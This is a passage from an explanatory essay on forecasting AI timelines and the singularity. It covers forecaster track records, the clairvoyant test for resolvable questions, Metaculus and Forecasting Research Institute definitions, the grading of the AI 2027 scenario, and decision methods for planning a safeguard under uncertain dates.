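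Real errors were larger than this version predicts, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the historical spread well.

The finding supports part of Kurzweil's method. People can extend a cost trend for decades and know roughly how wrong they are likely to be. But predicting a date for superhuman intelligence also requires knowing how much computing power is enough. Estimates of the brain's computing power at the 1992 workshop differed enough to shift that date by about 35 years, far more than the error in the trend.

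### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics and careful forecasters have also been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

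The institute also scored forecasts for three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. In 2026 the institute reported that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert on a newer panel was probably still underestimating progress.

Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon dioxide captured from the air than the world had achieved when the institute scored their forecasts. Overall, they were too cautious about software and too optimistic about heavy equipment, which agrees with what Albright found.

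These results weaken the case for dismissing fast AI progress because earlier enthusiasts were wrong, but they concern only test scores over about three years. AI companies work hard to raise these scores, and a forecaster who underestimated the gains may still be right about how long machines will take to surpass people at nearly everything. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and the 1997 victory over the champion did not lead to general intelligence.

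### Hits that people remember

Kurzweil's admirers often cite that match because in the 1980s he predicted it would happen by 1998. They also cite his 1990 forecast of portable computers connected to worldwide networks. Rennie grants that this forecast came true but doubts that it required much foresight. By 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers, and about 750,000 Americans paid for similar services. Other people also expected an online society, though few now remember who they were.

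A singularity forecast could also come true by chance. If a hundred people each name a different year of this century and the singularity occurs in that period, one of them will be exactly right, even if they all chose at random. Meteorologists can test their methods against thousands of days of weather, but no singularity forecast has yet come true, so nobody can work out which methods tend to get the date right. The failed forecasts are also few, and apart from the doomsday equation of 1960, which predicted when the population would become infinite rather than when a machine would arrive, most come from people who read one another. Vinge, for example, quoted Good and relied on Moravec's estimates.

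## How much detail a forecast needs for planning

Kurzweil never defined a computer, so he and his critics could argue about whether someone at a desk had a dozen of them. Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, can catch this fault before a forecast is published by using the clairvoyant test. Ronald Howard, who taught decision analysis at Stanford, used the idea of a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including every measurement, vote and news report, but makes no judgements. A forecast passes the test if she could say whether it came true without asking what it means.

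### Rewriting a forecast until it passes

The forecast "The singularity will come by 2045" fails the test. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether "singularity" means extremely fast change, superhuman intelligence or an unforeseeable future. She would then have to ask how fast, how intelligent or unforeseeable to whom, and whether a process that starts in 2044 and finishes in 2060 counts as coming by 2045.

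During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that Vinge's concept was too abstract for anyone to check for flaws. Hanson replied that he had asked about that one concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, the software tester Bach (2007) refused to take the singularity seriously until he saw "a workable test plan" for it.

For the claim about superhuman intelligence, such a plan could look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

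| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system does intellectual work better than the best human specialists. |
| Measure and threshold | It beats all ten specialists on at least 180 of 200 tasks. A named panel picks the specialists and the tasks in advance, keeps the tasks secret, and marks the work without knowing who did it. |
| Probability for each date | 10% by the end of 2030, 30% by 2035, 55% by 2045 and 75% by 2100. |
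| Speed of change | If the event happens, there is a 20% chance that world output grows by more than 20% in at least one of the next ten years. |
| Conditions | Neither the United States nor China bans training runs that use more computing power than the largest of 2026. |
| Warning signs | The best system passes at least 60 tasks by the end of 2028. If it passes fewer than 20, the forecaster will halve her probability for 2030. |

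The clairvoyant can now answer from the panel's records and official statistics. The panel, the tasks and the pass mark are the resolution criteria, and people who aren't clairvoyant can use them too.

A forecast needs probabilities as much as it needs clear definitions. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, point out that the standard measures of accuracy work only if the event is clear enough to resolve and the forecaster gives a numerical probability. Planners most need to know how likely the event is at different times, which a single date doesn't show. Someone who names 2045 may think 2030 is almost impossible or quite likely.

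The conditions a forecast assumes can change its probability a great deal. Suppose the forecaster's 55% by 2045 assumes no ban, but she thinks a ban has a 30% chance and would cut the probability to 10%. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 42%. Forecasters often leave such assumptions unstated. The AI Futures Project admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed none. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Researchers can also ask forecasters about conditions directly. In METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical developments.

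Planners need a separate forecast of the speed of change because superhuman or general AI does not guarantee explosive economic growth. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was that world output would be growing by 7.4% a year five years after general AI arrives. At that rate, output would double in about ten years, but the rate is far below the 20% a year that Nordhaus calls a singularity. Only 35 people had answered the question, so the figure is weak evidence about the economy.

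### How definitions move dates

A forecast can pass the clairvoyant test and still be about the wrong event. Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, both with detailed criteria. The original wording of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus now calls this "weakly general AI".

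Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the stronger question, which requires a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. The system must also assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, answer exam questions in many fields and solve programming problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

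| Forecast | Date of forecast | 25% by | Median | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

The two Metaculus medians are just over three years apart. Because both come from the same platform at the same time, their different definitions probably explain most of that gap. They explain less of the nearly twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the institute, which surveyed different people several months earlier. The Metaculus median for general AI in June 2026, which is a fairer comparison, was February 2033, still 17 years before the institute's.

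The institute's dates are also conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall probability by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057, about seven years later than a planner who missed the condition would expect.

Minor clauses in a forecasting question can matter as much as its main definition. The original Metaculus question allows fewer than ten copies of the entrance exam in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, so even a perfect score might not count. Metaculus also backdates its answers to the day developers first described the system in public, even if the judges decide later that it qualified. Forecasters in October 2026 could therefore give a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by September.

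The Forecasting Research Institute settles its question by whether most members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) agree that general AI exists. The clairvoyant could answer by counting their votes, but forecasters have to predict what the panel will believe as well as what machines will do. These two things are easy to confuse. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising its report after a critic found an error in how it had framed a question of this kind.

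A footnote in its 2026 article gives a second definition, under which general AI outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than nine lawyers in ten, but worse than the best one, could meet the main definition and not the footnote's, so the clairvoyant would have to ask which one the institute meant.

Some criteria also have little to do with what a planner fears or hopes for. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test defunct, yet both Metaculus questions include one. A comment on the *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a group of experienced forecasters, argues that judges might still be able to tell a machine from a person long after machines had transformed the economy. A machine could also pass the test and have little effect, perhaps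 because it was too expensive or because regulators restricted it. The commenter suggested forecasting economic growth instead.

### When detail makes a forecast less likely

Definitions, dates and conditions make a forecast clearer. Adding more events makes it less likely, because all of them have to happen. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will automate programming, then AI research, that progress will accelerate as a result, that machines will surpass people at nearly everything, and that the economy will then grow explosively. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is

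0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Each step seems likely, but the sequence will probably fail somewhere. With 90% steps, the result would be 59%.

A longer story often feels more plausible because each event explains the next, so people can judge the whole story more likely than one of its parts. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The longer prediction cannot be more likely, because the break happens whenever both events happen.

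The opposite mistake is to treat the probability of reaching superhuman machines in one particular way as the probability of reaching them at all. If the five-step sequence fails, machines might still surpass people in some other way. If the chance of that were 20%, the overall probability of superhuman machines would be at least 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%. Sceptics who multiply the probabilities of many steps have to show that each step is necessary.

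A forecast assigns probabilities to different outcomes, while a scenario follows one possible course of events in detail. A scenario is unlikely to come true in every detail, so a reader who treats it as a forecast commits the conjunction fallacy. One wrong detail is not a reason to dismiss it, because its purpose is to reveal consequences that a list of probabilities would miss, such as two government departments needing the same engineers in the same month.

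### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives many figures for specific dates. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027. Its machines then speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of the year.

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think its authors considered 2027 by far the most likely year, or the year by which the odds were even. In a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo, one of the authors, said his median had already moved to 2028 before publication, when it was too late to rewrite the story. According to its first footnote, the scenario shows something like the authors' mode, the single most likely year.

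A forecast's mode, its single most likely year, can be much earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 13%, 2029 11%, 2030 9% and 2031 8%, with smaller chances for every later year. Her mode is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 85% chance that 2027 is wrong. Her median is 2031, the year the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

The detail allowed the authors to check their work long before 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story with events, and the August 2026 update continues the comparison. Some of the results were:

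| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
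| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | The authors think it had not |

For each numerical prediction, the authors divided the actual pace by the predicted one. They concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In the story, the rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the acceleration would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029 rather than at the end of 2027. The authors also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which delayed the whole period further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

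Their result depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The acceleration would begin in about May 2027 at 84% and in about April 2028 at 58%. The authors had good reason not to let one topic dominate, but they did not choose the method in advance.

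By August 2026 they estimated the pace at 70 to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped some expired predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses. The two estimates therefore do not measure the same thing. A fixed list of predictions, weights and scoring rules, published with the scenario, would have reduced this problem.

Much of the rest of the story was too vague to grade. One reader complained that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counted as a success the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", although the story never said how often. In the comments, another reader observed that nobody could grade the claim that a model was "aligned", meaning that it reliably had the goals its makers intended, until something went wrong. The grading therefore tests the story's account of revenue and programming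 much better than its account of danger, which matters most to many of its readers.

### False precision

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that people should not base important decisions on the forecasting model behind the story, because it has neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good record against data. He showed that many different curves fit the past time horizons about equally well, and that the model performed poorly when run backwards. He thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident.

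The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of this. Correcting the mistakes that critics had found, along with a few other changes, moved one median forecast for "superhuman coders" from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. But the response defends putting numbers on the future, on the grounds that the alternative is intuition, which is no more certain and is harder to correct. It compares the AI 2027 story to a war game about Taiwan, which can prepare officers for a war without predicting its course.

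*The Practical Value of Flawed Models* goes further and argues that most people underreact to the possibility of rapid AI progress, so those who change their plans because of *AI 2027* may be acting more robustly than those who ignore it. This may be true of some people, but it does not make the model more accurate, because a faulty model can lead someone to a good decision by luck.

Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the decision. If the estimated probability fell from 55% to 30%, that would reverse a choice that is worthwhile only above 40%, but not one that is worthwhile above 5%. Stating a median to the month was misleading when correcting errors could move it by 27 months, but the model could still have been useful for some purposes.

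Adding inputs does not necessarily make a model better, because one wrong input can outweigh several good ones. A reader's comment on the grading article quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's detailed 2020 model of AI timelines. According to the retrospective, her estimates of spending and computing costs were good, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year is a 14-fold gain, while 200% a year is a gain of about 59,000-fold.

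In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much simpler calculation alongside its full model. It uses three numbers: how much AI currently speeds up programmers, how quickly that speed-up grows, and how large it will be at the milestone where companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months.

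| Assumption | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| The milestone needs a 32-fold speed-up | 25 |
| Programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast | 33 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

Measuring the present speed-up more accurately would therefore do more to pin down the date than deciding exactly how large the final speed-up must be. The milestone still fails the clairvoyant test, because it depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face, and the clairvoyant sees only what happens. A forecaster could replace the milestone with an observable event, such as the leading company employing fewer than ten people to write or check code.

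### A safeguard that takes six years to build

Suppose that in late 2026 a planner is considering a safeguard against a dangerous event that AI might cause. Building it takes six years and costs 1 unit of money. If the event happens soon after the safeguard is ready, it averts a loss of 20. She will be able to reconsider in five years, and a safeguard begun then would be ready at the end of 2037. Starting now therefore makes a difference only if the event comes between 2033 and 2037. If *p* is the probability of that, starting now pays when

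20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

She consults two forecasters, Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2033 | 35% | 5% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 25% | 8% |
| Later or never | 40% | 87% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2060 |
| Expected gain from starting now | 4.0 | 0.6 |

The two medians, 2036 and 2060, are 24 years apart, but both forecasters should advise the planner to build, so her decision does not depend on which date is better. She should not average the medians, since 2048 is outside the period that matters. If she trusts both forecasters equally, she can instead average their probabilities for 2033 to 2037, which gives 16.5%.

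The published forecasts would support the same choice. If the probability is spread evenly between the published dates, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give general AI a roughly 7% chance of arriving in those five years, and Metaculus forecasters give it nearly 20%. The planner would have to judge separately how likely general AI is to cause the event she fears.

Other details could reverse the decision:

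| New detail | Ana's expected gain | Ben's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's median moves to 2080, but his 8% does not change | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| In half of the cases, clear signs would appear early enough to build the safeguard later | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| The safeguard works only 60% of the time | 2.0 | −0.04 |
| Ana moves 22 percentage points from 2033–37 to the years before 2033 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

In the last case, Ana becomes more worried about AI but loses her reason to build this safeguard, because it would probably be finished too late. An earlier date can weaken the case for some kinds of preparation. She might instead recommend a weaker safeguard that takes one year to build.

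Relying on one forecaster is risky because it leaves out the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A single typical expert's forecast would therefore show only half the variance, and a range about 70% as wide as it should be.

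### Plans that do not depend on one date

Forecasters sometimes disagree so much that a planner does not know which probabilities to use. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts start with several plans instead of an agreed forecast. They use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to improve it. They often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any plan could have achieved in that future.

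The planner could apply this to her safeguard. Her third option is to spend 0.3 now on designs, land and permits. Completing the safeguard would then take two years and cost another 0.9. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including the loss of 20 if the safeguard is not ready.

| Plan | Event in 2034, one year's warning | Event in 2034, three years' warning | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
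| Build now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare, then finish after a warning | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Wait for a warning | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Building now has a maximum regret of 1, which occurs if nothing happens, compared with 19.3 for preparing and 19 for waiting. If she could rule out a warning as short as one year, preparing would be the best plan, with a maximum regret of 0.3. The most useful extra detail is therefore the length of the warning, not the date of the event.

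Robust methods still require some estimate of probability. A planner who considered only regret would build the safeguard even against an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Building now is also robust only over a certain range of dates, because a safeguard finished at the end of 2032 would not help if the event came in 2030.

Titotal advised people to make plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty", and the AI Futures Project agreed but pointed out that the phrase can mean very different things. If it means that the event is equally likely in each of the next thousand years, the five years that matter to the planner have a total probability of 0.5%, and she should not build. If it means giving 10% weight to company researchers who put a 60% chance on those years, their forecast alone contributes 6%, and she should build.

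Preparing first and finishing after a warning is a form of planning with trigger points, in which the planner decides in advance which observation will start the next stage. Britain's Environment Agency uses this approach to protect London from flooding. It monitors sea level and other conditions, and plans to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070. This works because the sea rises slowly and engineers can measure it. Someone planning for AI could use the indicators of economic and AI progress in the same way, by attaching a threshold and an action to each.

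But a trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to notice it, agree on a response and carry out that response. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI after 28 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from about 8 months to almost ten years. On this forecast, a planner who waited for weakly general AI and then needed six years would probably be too late. If earlier preparation had cut the remaining work to two years, she would have slightly better than even odds of finishing in time, as long as she noticed the trigger at once.

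Forecasts themselves make poor triggers for long projects. In October 2025, the median answer to the question that Anthony (2020) posted on Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was June 2033. By June 2026 it had moved only to February 2033, but by late October it was November 2030. A planner who had decided to start a six-year project when the median came within six years would have waited in June, when it was more than six and a half years away. By late October it was only four years away, so her project would have finished two years after the median date.

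Direct indicators may not give a clear signal either. The AI Futures Project intended to follow revenue, time horizons and studies of programmers' productivity throughout 2026, but still expected that nobody could be highly confident at the end of the year whether the rapid acceleration would begin in 2027. A planner can respond by setting her trigger low and accepting false alarms. If a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, she can build up to nineteen unnecessary safeguards for each one that works without losing overall. She could accept far fewer false alarms if each one meant closing an industry for a year.

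### What to specify

A forecast needs every detail that could change the decision it informs, and no others. *Dimensionalizing Forecast Value* explains that information has little value to someone who would do the same thing whatever it turned out to be. Before paying for a forecast, a planner can list her options, work out what would make her switch from one to another, and ask only about that.

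The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI will arrive while she is studying, she might still go. She needs to know how likely machines are to take over legal work before she has earned back the cost, but not whether superintelligence would follow in eight months or ten years, or which company would build it.

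The institute's requirement that a system be commercially available and reasonably cheap suits her question well, since a machine that no law firm can buy will not take her job. The same definition would be wrong for a safeguard against accidents inside AI companies, where the danger could begin with an unreleased system, however expensive it is to run.
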